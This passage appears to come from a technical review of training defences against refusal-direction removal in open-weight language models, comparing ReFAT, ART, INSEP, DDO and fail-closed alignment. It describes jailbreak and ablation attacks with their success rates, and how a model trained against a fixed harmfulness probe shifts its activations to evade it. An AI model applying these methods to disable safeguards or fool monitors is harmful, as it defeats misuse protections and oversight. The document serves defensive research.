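ReFAT did worse than no defence, with higher average harm under four of the five attacks and a lower composite score on five of the eight models. But if only the most harmful attack on each model is counted, ReFAT did slightly better, with a composite of 0.23 compared with 0.17 for the undefended models. ART scored 0.40 on that measure and INSEP 0.74.

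Surprisingly, training on refusals can make a model less safe. This is clearest under prefilling, where ReFAT raised harm on Qwen2.5 7B from 0.10 to 0.53. Adding training on harmful prefixes reduced harm to 0.20, still twice the original figure. The fine-tuning may have weakened the model's existing safety training, as refusal training seems to have done in Xie and colleagues' GCG tests. Or the reimplementation may differ in an important way from Yu and colleagues' method, which is plausible given how much the original paper leaves unclear.

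Poorly chosen settings are a less likely cause. Brugere and colleagues tried 100 configurations of ReFAT on Qwen2.5 7B, varying settings including the removal probability, the share of layers and the size of the LoRA matrices. They then tested three configurations in full, and the best reached a composite score of 0.40, against 0.50 for the undefended model in the same comparison. The benchmark doesn't include a run of the same code with the removal switched off, which would show whether the harm comes from the removal or from the rest of the training.

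The two teams that retrained ReFAT therefore disagree about it, though they mostly used different models. Both tested Mistral 7B and found a modest benefit. In Muhamed and colleagues' tests, ReFAT lowered the success rate of removal from 86.3% of requests to 57.6%, and in Brugere and colleagues' benchmark it raised the composite score from 0.25 to 0.37. It seems that ReFAT can protect strongly against the standard removal attack, but that other researchers can't count on getting this protection from the published description.

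Fail-closed alignment, which like ReFAT doesn't train on harmful prefixes, is also weak to prefilling. Coalson and Hong found that prefilling still succeeded on 83.5% to 87.5% of requests against the fail-closed version of Llama-3 8B, although the method lowered the average over five models from 49.6% to 21.7%.

### Penalising harmful answers under removal

In *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses are Susceptible to Simple Attacks*, Kuo, Smith and Yadav (2026) found that defences against harmful fine-tuning often fail when the refusal direction is removed, a technique commonly called "abliteration". In response, they proposed abliteration-resistant tuning (ART).

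1. Compute a difference in means at every layer of the current model.
2. For each layer in turn, edit that layer's weights to remove its direction, and measure how much likelier a set of harmful answers becomes.
3. Keep the edit that makes the harmful answers likeliest.
4. Find the change in weights that would make those answers less likely in the edited model.
5. Apply that change to the unedited model, together with an ordinary training step that preserves its other answers.

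The loss for the fourth step is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{ar}} = -\log\big(\mathrm{CE}_{\tilde\theta}(y^-)+\varepsilon\big),$$

where $\tilde\theta$ stands for the edited weights, $y^-$ for a harmful answer and $\varepsilon$ for a small constant. The cross-entropy CE measures how unlikely the edited model finds the answer, so lowering the loss makes the answer less likely. Ignoring $\varepsilon$, the slope of the loss is $-1/\mathrm{CE}$. At a cross-entropy of 0.5 the push has a strength of 2, and at 4 it has weakened to 0.25. Without the logarithm, training would push just as hard against answers that are already very unlikely, which could damage the model's language in general.

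Like ReFAT, ART recomputes the directions as the model changes. But it edits only one layer at a time and picks the one where the edit does the most damage, so it includes a small search for the worst case. The bigger difference is that ReFAT trains the model to refuse when the direction is missing, while ART only lowers the probability of harmful answers in that state. The model can therefore meet ART's objective by saying almost anything that isn't harmful. It is also unclear whether ART's fifth step trains on refusals, because the paper uses the same symbol for refusals in one place and harmless prompts in another.

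Brugere and colleagues found that, in a sample of 500 harmful requests, the ART version of Llama-3.2 1B gave at least 163 evasive replies, such as "I'm not sure what you're asking me to do". The team followed up on all 163 by asking the model to continue or by repeating the request, and none led to a harmful answer. In 159 cases the model repeated its reply word for word. Such replies are safe, but the model also gave them to harmless requests, where only 67% of its answers addressed the question.

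Kuo and colleagues report that ART lowered the success rate of removal from 93% to 49% on Gemma-3 1B and from 99% to 65% on Llama-3.1 8B. On the Gemma model, the success rate of prefilling fell from 20% to 5%, but prefilling combined with removal still worked on 67% of requests. The share of harmless instructions that the model refused rose from 0% to 11%. The attack success rates are high partly because the team counted an attack as successful if any of the many settings they tried produced a harmful answer. They acknowledge that none of the defences they tested makes an attacked model as safe as an unattacked one.

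In the benchmark, ART lowered average harm from 0.50 to 0.35 and had a better composite score than no defence on six of the eight base models. Brugere and colleagues tested ART alone, although Kuo and colleagues designed it to be added to other defences. ART therefore seems to give a partial benefit, which at least one other team has reproduced.

### Interfering with the attacker's estimate

Instead of teaching the model to refuse without a direction, a developer can try to keep the attacker from finding it. INSEP does this by training the model to bring harmful and harmless activations closer together along the difference in means. With $p$ for an activation's component along that direction, it lowers the separability

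$$d = \frac{\big(\mathbb{E}_{\text{harmful}}[p]-\mathbb{E}_{\text{harmless}}[p]\big)^2}{\mathrm{Var}_{\text{harmful}}[p]+\mathrm{Var}_{\text{harmless}}[p]}.$$

If the averages are 4 and 1 and each variance is 0.5, then $d=9$. If training moves the averages to 2 and 1.5 and the variances stay the same, $d$ falls to 0.25. Dividing by the variances stops the model from lowering $d$ by shrinking all its activations. Other loss terms train the model to match the original model's refusals and helpful answers, and to refuse after a compliant opening.

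INSEP had the best average composite on all eight models, and it still led the overall average when the team excluded prefilling. The main weakness of these tests is that the attacks estimated their directions from prompts that largely overlap with INSEP's training prompts. In one experiment on Llama-3.2 1B, the team used a separate collection of prompts and still found almost no harm (0.03, against 0.49 for the undefended model). But worst-case harm rose to 0.33 when the attacker could also use other token positions. Extending the training to five positions reduced that to 0.13. The team did not test an attacker who uses optimisation to find a new direction in the defended model, as Coalson and Hong did with RDO.

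Muhamed and colleagues' method, DDO, leaves the refusal mechanism alone and adds a decoy. It rewires a few neurons so that they read the refusal component $a$ and write a signal in a perpendicular direction, with a size proportional to

$$g(a) = \beta a^2\,\sigma(\beta a),$$

where $\sigma$ is the logistic function and $\beta$ sets how sharply the neuron responds. With $\beta=1$, a harmful prompt with $a=4$ produces a decoy of about 15.7, and a harmless one with $a=1$ produces about 0.7. The decoy then dominates the difference in means. On Llama-3, DDO lowered the success rate of standard removal from 85.1% to 1.8%, and one optimisation run takes about two minutes. Stronger attacks still succeeded up to 65% of the time.

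Muhamed and colleagues prove that a strong enough decoy keeps the attacker's direction nearly perpendicular to the true refusal direction. That doesn't fully explain the protection. The attacker's direction is the difference between the two groups' average activations, so ablating it still removes that difference at the layer and token where it was measured. Refusal probably survives because other layers can write the signal again.

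AMRA, which Truong proposed in 2026, replaces the model's refusal activations with random stand-ins and adjusts the later weights that take them as input. It scored low on harm in the benchmark but had the worst composite score because it often damaged the model. On Gemma-2 2B, only 17% of answers addressed the question. Extended refusal, which Abu Shairah and colleagues proposed in 2025, trains the model to give longer refusals, which spreads the refusal signal over more tokens. According to Brugere and colleagues, Abu Shairah's team tested it on three models of up to 7 billion parameters, used only the standard attack, and did not compare it with other defences.

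None of the defences in the benchmark protects against an attacker who fine-tunes the weights. Brugere and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3.2 1B on harmful data for 100 steps, and harm reached 0.71 to 0.79 with every defence, compared with 0.73 without one. Kuo and colleagues likewise found that ART alone made no difference to fine-tuning attacks. Resistance to removal also helps only if the developer never releases the original weights, because an attacker could otherwise remove the refusal direction from those.

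### Who ran the tests, and on which models

Researchers with a rival method ran every comparison in this section, and their own method usually ranked at or near the top. This can happen without any unfairness, because a team knows how to tune its own method and usually runs the others with default settings or released weights. Brugere and colleagues reduced this problem on one model by giving INSEP and four of its rivals the same number of trial configurations. Two of the teams also overlap, since Virginia Smith co-wrote both the ART and the DDO papers.

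The comparisons also overlap very little. The benchmark leaves out DeepRefusal, fail-closed alignment and DDO, which appeared after the team had finished its tests. Muhamed and colleagues tested neither DeepRefusal nor fail-closed alignment. Of these studies, only the one that proposed fail-closed alignment tests it, and none compares it directly with ReFAT.

None of these tests covers a defended model with more than 14 billion parameters, and Coalson and Hong ran their removal attacks only on models of up to 9 billion, although the attack itself works on much larger models. Larger models may already have more redundant refusal mechanisms, which could make the training easier or unnecessary.

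Reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before they answer, are another gap in the testing. Coalson and Hong excluded them and warn that training these models to reason may produce nonlinear refusal mechanisms, to which removing directions may not apply. Two of the teams tested Qwen3 models, which can run with or without written reasoning, but their main results don't separate the two modes. Intermediate steps could give a model more chances to recognise a harmful request after losing its refusal direction, but they could also give a removal attack more tokens on which to suppress that recognition.

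## What the trained models show about how refusal is represented

Ablation training rewards a model for refusing when its refusal direction has been removed, but the loss doesn't determine how the model does this. Researchers have tried to find out by adding and removing directions in the trained models.

### Four outcomes and their predictions

Refusal could move to another single direction. It could spread over several directions that the model needs together, or over several that each suffice alone. It could also take a nonlinear form, which no single direction captures. The table shows how a model should behave in each case.

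| Outcome | Adding one direction to harmless prompts | Removing one direction | Removing every direction found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moved | Refuses, if it is the new direction | Complies, if it is the new direction | Complies |
| Spread | Refuses | Complies | Complies |
| Redundant | Refuses | Refuses | Complies, if the search found them all |
| Nonlinear | Mixed results | May comply on some prompts | Depends on the dimensions the model uses |

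Researchers can distinguish spread refusal from redundant refusal by removing one direction at a time, but not by adding directions, because a large enough signal along any of the directions triggers refusal in both cases.

The DeepRefusal results include a case where training moved the refusal direction. Llama-3 8B trained with a low removal probability mostly resisted removal of its original refusal direction but not of its new one.

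Removing enough dimensions can disable refusal even when it is represented nonlinearly. Suppose that harmless prompts lie at $(0,0)$, that harmful prompts lie at $(2,0)$, $(-2,0)$, $(0,2)$ or $(0,-2)$, and that the model refuses anything at least 2 units from the origin. Both groups average $(0,0)$, so the usual estimate, the difference in means, is zero and gives no direction. Adding $(2,0)$ makes the model refuse harmless prompts, but it also moves the harmful prompt at $(-2,0)$ to the origin, where the model complies. Removing the first coordinate disables refusal for half of the harmful prompts, and removing both disables it for all of them.

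### Ten learned directions in Llama-3 8B

Coalson and Hong tested ten directions in Llama-3 8B. Fail-closed alignment had found each one while training the model with the earlier ones removed. They added each direction to the activations on 200 harmless Alpaca instructions and counted how often the model still complied. They also removed the first direction, then the first two, and so on up to ten, while the model responded to 200 harmful requests. They ran the same tests on a variant whose training removed only the latest direction in each round.

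| Result on Llama-3 8B | Training removed all directions found so far | Training removed only the latest |
|---|---|---|
| Attack success, nothing removed | 0% | 0% |
| Attack success, all ten removed | 1% | 97% |
| Directions that cut compliance below 80% when added | 5 | 5 |
| Directions that cut compliance below 10% when added | 3 | 1 |

Both versions learned several directions that trigger refusal when added, but only the version trained with the whole list removed could refuse without them.

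The 1% result is strong evidence that this model can refuse without any of the ten directions, but it doesn't show that each of the ten works independently. With all ten removed, something outside the list must be producing the refusals, and that mechanism could also explain the low attack success rates at every earlier step. The last round of training removed the same ten directions and rewarded the model for refusing without them, so only the test prompts were new to it.

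Redundancy or a nonlinear mechanism is a better explanation than refusal having simply moved to an eleventh direction, which is unlikely. If refusal had moved, a new search on the finished model should have found the new direction, but most refusals survived removal of the direction the search found.

A more direct test of redundancy would use the checkpoints saved after each round. If the third-round checkpoint refuses with the first three directions removed but complies when the fourth is also removed, the fourth direction must have been carrying refusal at that stage. Repeating this for every round would show how many of the ten directions were ever sufficient for refusal.

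The other variant, which had the 97% result, seems to have needed several of its directions together. Coalson and Hong describe a steady rise in its attack success rate as directions were removed. A fully redundant model would also comply after losing every direction it could use, but its attack success rate would stay near zero until the last one was gone. The average rate may still hide differences between prompts, with some refusals depending on two directions and others on six.

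The addition test has a similar gap because it leaves the other directions in place. Later layers may convert the added signal into one of the other refusal signals, so five directions that each trigger refusal could all act through the same mechanism. Adding each direction while removing the other nine would test this.

Coalson and Hong repeated the addition test on two more fail-closed models. They also counted the directions that were significantly more active on harmful prompts than on harmless ones.

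| Model | Compliance below 80% | Below 50% | Below 10% | More active on harmful prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3 8B | 5 | 3 | 3 | 8 |
| Gemma-2 2B | 6 | 4 | 2 | 8 |
| Gemma-2 9B | 4 | 2 | 2 | 7 |

These directions come from different stages of training, and several still trigger refusal in the final model. This suggests that later rounds added new ways of refusing rather than simply replacing the old ones. But only two or three directions in each model have a strong effect, so each model probably has far fewer than ten effective ways to refuse.

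Some evidence also suggests redundancy at the level of individual neurons. The researchers switched off "safety neurons", which matter for harmful prompts but not for harmless ones. In three of the four original models, this raised attack success to at least 85% while general accuracy dropped by less than 8%. The fail-closed models lost about 19% of their accuracy before attack success passed 85%. Any answer that doesn't open with a refusal phrase counts as a successful attack, so some of the later successes may be poor answers from a damaged model. This would make the fail-closed models look less robust than they are.

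### What prompt attacks leave active

The team also measured the cosine similarity between Llama-3's activations and each learned direction. For the first five directions, it was 0.07 to 0.08 on plain harmful requests and at most 0.03 on harmless ones. GCG lowered all five cosines by 10 to 15%. AutoDAN and PAIR lowered the first two by 53 to 58% and the next three by 25 to 45%.

After an AutoDAN or PAIR attack, the first two directions were only about as active as on harmless prompts, with cosines near 0.03. The other three kept cosines of roughly 0.04 to 0.06. This unevenness is good evidence that the directions carry partly separate signals. If all five carried the same signal, an attack should have weakened them by about the same proportion.

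The attacks weaken all five directions but never remove all of them. This is more accurate than Coalson and Hong's conclusion that no attack suppresses all the directions at once. It is still uncertain whether the remaining activity causes the refusals. Comparing successful and failed attacks could help answer this, but PAIR succeeded on only three of 200 requests against this model. The fail-closed version of Gemma-2 9B would be better for this comparison, since FlipAttack succeeded against it on 43 of 200 requests.

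The last five directions had cosines near zero on every kind of prompt. The researchers suggest that later training may have led the model to encode refusal in nonlinear ways that a search for directions can't capture. This could happen if positive and negative values along a direction cancel out in the average, as in the nonlinear example above.

However, the search procedure may provide a simpler explanation. It accepted a new direction of length 1 if the part outside the span of the earlier directions was longer than 0.00001, so a candidate could pass with 99.9999% of its squared length inside that span. Coalson and Hong then measured activity only along the part outside the span, which might have little to do with refusal. This may be true of most of the last five directions. At least three of them were still slightly more active on harmful prompts, since eight of the ten passed that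 test, so they aren't all pure noise.

The researchers acknowledge that they can't fully explain why their method works. Refusal survives when all ten directions are removed together, but the remaining mechanism could be nonlinear, or it could use linear directions that the search missed.

### Concept cones in ordinary chat models

Chat models can have many refusal directions even without ablation training. *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, which Tom Wollschläger and colleagues presented at the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML) in 2025, searched for whole regions of them in models from the Gemma 2, Qwen2.5 and Llama-3 families. The team calls such a region a concept cone. Given perpendicular vectors $\mathbf{b}_1,\dots,\mathbf{b}_N$ of length 1, the cone is

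$$\mathcal{R}_N = \Big\{\sum_{i=1}^{N}\lambda_i\mathbf{b}_i \;:\; \lambda_i \ge 0\Big\}\setminus\{\mathbf{0}\}.$$

With two vectors, the cone is a quarter of a plane. Every direction in the cone should trigger refusal when added and disable it when removed. To check this, the team sampled 256 directions from each cone. They found cones of up to five dimensions in every model they tested. Within the Qwen2.5 family, larger models supported cones of higher dimension.

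A cone can contain infinitely many refusal directions and still not be redundant, because removing any one of them disables refusal. In the spread model described earlier, the signals are $(2,2)$ and the threshold is 3. Removing the diagonal leaves a sum of 0 and removing either coordinate leaves 2, so each removal disables refusal. Adding 3 units in any direction within the quarter-plane makes the model refuse a harmless prompt at $(0,0)$. Every direction in the quarter-plane passes both tests, although the model uses only the sum of the two signals, which is a single direction.

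This simple explanation works less well for larger cones. If refusal depended on the sum of five equal signals, removing one would stop refusal only if losing a fifth of the total were enough. The weakest directions in each cone became less effective as the number of dimensions grew, as expected if they all overlapped with one main direction. But in Gemma-2 2B, trying a few different directions from the cone and keeping the best one for each prompt worked better than generating the same number of answers with one direction removed, which suggests that the directions aren't interchangeable.

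### Two meanings of independence

Perpendicular directions can still affect each other inside a model. When Wollschläger and colleagues removed one refusal direction from Gemma-2 2B, a perpendicular one became weaker in later layers, because those layers combine signals in nonlinear ways. They therefore define a stricter condition, representational independence. Two directions $\lambda$ and $\mu$ are representationally independent if, at every layer $l$ considered,

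$$\cos\big(\mathbf{x}^{(l)},\lambda\big)=\cos\big(\mathbf{x}^{(l)}_{\text{abl}(\mu)},\lambda\big) \quad\text{and}\quad \cos\big(\mathbf{x}^{(l)},\mu\big)=\cos\big(\mathbf{x}^{(l)}_{\text{abl}(\lambda)},\mu\big),$$

where $\mathbf{x}^{(l)}_{\text{abl}(\mu)}$ is the activation after removing $\mu$ throughout the model. In other words, removing one direction doesn't change how strongly the activations point along the other.

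The team penalized violations of this condition in their gradient search and found several directions that nearly met it. Each could disable refusal on some prompts, though those found later did so less often. In Gemma-2 2B, attack success rose with every extra direction they removed. Removing four or more gave a higher success rate than removing the difference in means. Removing several differences in means taken from different layers brought no such gain. This is good evidence that the independent directions contribute separately to refusal.

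Prompts can also suppress these directions. The team optimised GCG suffixes to weaken the first independent direction, and the suffixes produced harmful answers 36% of the time, about as often as removing that direction did.

But representational independence doesn't guarantee redundancy. In the spread model, removing the first signal leaves the second unchanged at 2, so the two are representationally independent. The model complies anyway, because it refuses only when the total reaches 3. Fail-closed alignment aims for a different kind of independence, in which either signal can cause refusal without the other. Wollschläger and colleagues' directions lack this property on prompts where removing one of them is enough to get a harmful answer.

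The search optimised all the directions for the same target answers, which may have kept it from finding fully distinct mechanisms.

### Many directions with one effect

Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026), in *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, computed 11 directions from different kinds of refusal, including refusals of unsafe requests, questions that lack necessary information, and tasks the model can't perform. In Gemma-2 9B, the cosines between directions were typically 0.4 to 0.6, and some pairs were nearly perpendicular.

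Despite these differences, adding any of the directions had nearly the same effect. As the team increased the strength, the model refused more requests, both those it should refuse and those it should answer. The directions differed mainly in the style of answer they produced, such as whether the model cited a policy or asked for clarification.

A shared component would explain this. The directions $(1,1,0)/\sqrt{2}$ and $(1,0,1)/\sqrt{2}$ have a cosine of 0.5, and adding either one increases the first coordinate by the same amount. If that coordinate controls whether the model refuses and the others control the wording, the two directions will produce the same refusal rate in different styles. Coalson and Hong's finding that several distinct directions trigger refusal is therefore weak evidence of several mechanisms.

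Removing directions revealed larger differences between the kinds of refusal. Removing the direction for unsafe requests nearly eliminated safety refusals, but the model still refused about 30 to 50% of incomplete, unanswerable or unsupported requests. When Joad and colleagues computed one direction from a mixture of all 11 categories, removing it reduced every kind of refusal, which suggests that the different kinds share a weakness.

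### Features that switch on when others are gone

Sparse autoencoders provide another kind of evidence. These are small networks that describe an activation as a combination of many features, only a few of which are active at a time. *Beyond I'm Sorry, I Can't* (Prakash, Yeo and colleagues, 2026) used them to search for the features behind refusal in Gemma-2 2B and Llama-3.1 8B. The search began with features close to the refusal direction and kept those whose removal clearly changed the probability that the answer would begin with "I", as many refusals do. On 861 harmful prompts, removing the selected features produced harmful answers 33% of the time in Gemma and 70% of the time in Llama. Removing the same number of randomly chosen active features produced harmful answers to five prompts in Gemma and none in Llama.

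Many of the selected features were inactive on the prompts where removing them seemed to matter. When the team removed only the active features, successful attacks dropped from about 280 to 103 in Gemma and from about 600 to 372 in Llama. The inactive features apparently switch on when the model loses the active ones, and then help restore refusal. The team calls this a hydra effect, after the monster that grows new heads.

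Where these features activate makes it less clear that they are spare detectors of harm. In Llama, 74% of them activated at the system tokens, nearly always at the marker that opens the text. A token's activation depends only on that token and earlier ones, so the activation at the opening marker can't contain information about the request. The features there may still affect refusal, because later tokens attend to that position, but they can't be detecting harm in the request.

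Prakash and colleagues found some support for such an effect in Gemma. When they raised the features' activity at the opening marker and asked about the benefits of meditation, the model called meditation harmful, and at higher settings it refused to answer. In Llama, the same change produced only an occasional "no". Which features are found also depends on the autoencoder, since two trained from different random seeds may share only about 30% of their features.

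The silent features don't protect against the standard removal attack. In Coalson and Hong's tests, removing a single direction disabled most refusals in the original Gemma-2 2B. One possible reason is that the backup features write much of their signal along the same direction as the features they replace. The attack removes that direction at every layer, so it would remove the backup signal too. Ablation training, by contrast, rewards the model for developing a backup that doesn't use this direction.

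### Concentration after latent adversarial training

In *Latent Adversarial Training Improves the Representation of Refusal*, Abbas, Petrova and colleagues compared three versions of Llama-2 7B to see how latent adversarial training (LAT) affects refusal: the original chat model, a version trained with LAT perturbations at layer 4, and one trained with perturbations to the token embeddings.

They paired 100 harmful prompts with 100 harmless ones and recorded the difference in layer 14 activations for each pair. They then used singular value decomposition to split the variation in these differences into perpendicular components. They also computed a refusal direction for each model and removed it while the model responded to 520 harmful requests. The last column of the table shows how often each model still refused, so a higher number is better for the defender.

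| Version of Llama-2 7B | First component | Second component | Refusals after removing own direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 49.4% | 4.8% | 20.4% |
| Embedding perturbations | 43.8% | 4.8% | 38.1% |
| LAT | 54% | 20% | 16.9% |

In the LAT model, two components account for about 74% of the variation, compared with 54% in the original model. The direction from the LAT model also produced the most effective attack on all three versions. The team concludes that LAT concentrates refusal and makes it easier to approximate with a single vector.

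The first part of that conclusion is better supported than the second. Most of the increase came from the second component, which grew from 5% to 20%, while the first grew by about 5 percentage points. The first component's share of the variation in the top two fell from 91% in the original model to 73% in the LAT model. By this measure, LAT made the difference between harmful and harmless prompts more two-dimensional. The components also describe how activations vary, which isn't the same as what causes refusal.

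The evidence that LAT increases vulnerability to removal is weak. With the refusal direction removed, the original model refused 20.4% of requests and the LAT model refused 16.9%, with overlapping 95% confidence intervals. The embedding-trained model's advantage is much larger than this 3.5-point difference and unlikely to be chance. Abbas and colleagues therefore give good evidence that LAT didn't make this model's representation of refusal redundant, but not that it made the model more vulnerable.

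### Safe answers without refusals

A model can also avoid harmful answers without learning to refuse. *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* (2026) describes an experiment on a Llama-3 8B model from which the refusal direction had already been removed. The training uses a probe, a simple classifier that reads an activation $\mathbf{h}$ and gives it a harmfulness score. For a single linear probe, the score and the loss on each token of the model's answer are

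$$z(\mathbf{h})=\mathbf{w}^{\mathsf T}\mathbf{h}+b, \qquad \mathcal{L}_{\text{probe}}=\max\big(0,\;1+z(\mathbf{h})\big).$$

A positive score means harmful, and the loss reaches zero when the score is $-1$ or lower. A KL penalty keeps the model's ordinary answers close to the original ones.

If the probe stays fixed, the model learns to evade it. Suppose harmful answers have a value of 4 along the probe's direction, harmless ones have a value of 1, and the boundary is at 2. Lowering every activation by 3 gives harmful answers a value of 1, or a score of $-1$ relative to the boundary, so the loss disappears. The two groups are still 3 units apart, and the answers can be as harmful as before. Updating the probe after each training step prevents this. With these updates, the model gave harmful answers much less often.

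A fixed target is less dangerous in ablation training. DeepRefusal also uses a fixed direction, but its loss depends on whether the model refuses, so moving the activations doesn't lower the loss unless the answer changes too.

The models trained with updated probes rarely refused and often treated harmful requests as harmless. For example, when asked for a tutorial on making a bomb, one model gave a recipe for chicken fajitas, which it described as a "bomb dish". *Fine-tuning with Harmfulness Probes Leads to Natural Refusals*, an ICML 2026 abstract on the same approach, calls such answers soft refusals and says that the models sometimes changed the subject instead.

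The fuller paper reports that these models resist the usual removal attack, and attributes this to the lack of explicit refusals in training. A newly trained probe could still detect harmfulness about as well as in the original model. This is useful for monitoring and distinguishes the method from INSEP, which makes harmful and harmless activations harder to tell apart. However, it may also give an attacker another direction to try removing.

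A standard judge would score the fajita recipe as safe, just as it would score a refusal. That may be good enough for someone who wants to prevent misuse. But the model has hardly learned to refuse, so the low attack success rate would not show anything about how it represents refusal.

### What attack success rates leave open

Models that resist prompt attacks about equally well can still rely on very different mechanisms. In Coalson and Hong's tests on Llama-3 8B, DeepRefusal, LAT and refusal training with prefixes gave similar protection against prompt attacks, but removing the difference-in-means direction succeeded as an attack far more often on the LAT model than on the other two.

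A low attack success rate after ablating the refusal direction can mean that the model represents refusal redundantly, but it can also mean that refusal has moved to a different direction, that the attacker estimated the direction badly, or that the edit broke the model.

Redundant refusal directions could still fail together if they all depend on the separate harmfulness signal that Zhao and colleagues found. Removing refusal directions would never expose that weakness. Measuring that signal in fail-closed models during successful PAIR or PAP attacks would show whether this happens.

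Coalson and Hong ran the joint-removal test only on models trained with their own procedure and its variant. Running it on ReFAT and DeepRefusal models would show whether removing one direction in training can also produce redundancy. Those methods don't produce a list of directions, so researchers would have to build one from the finished model by repeatedly finding a direction and removing it, while keeping the earlier ones removed. The number of directions removed before refusal fails would give a fairer comparison than the success rate after removing one.
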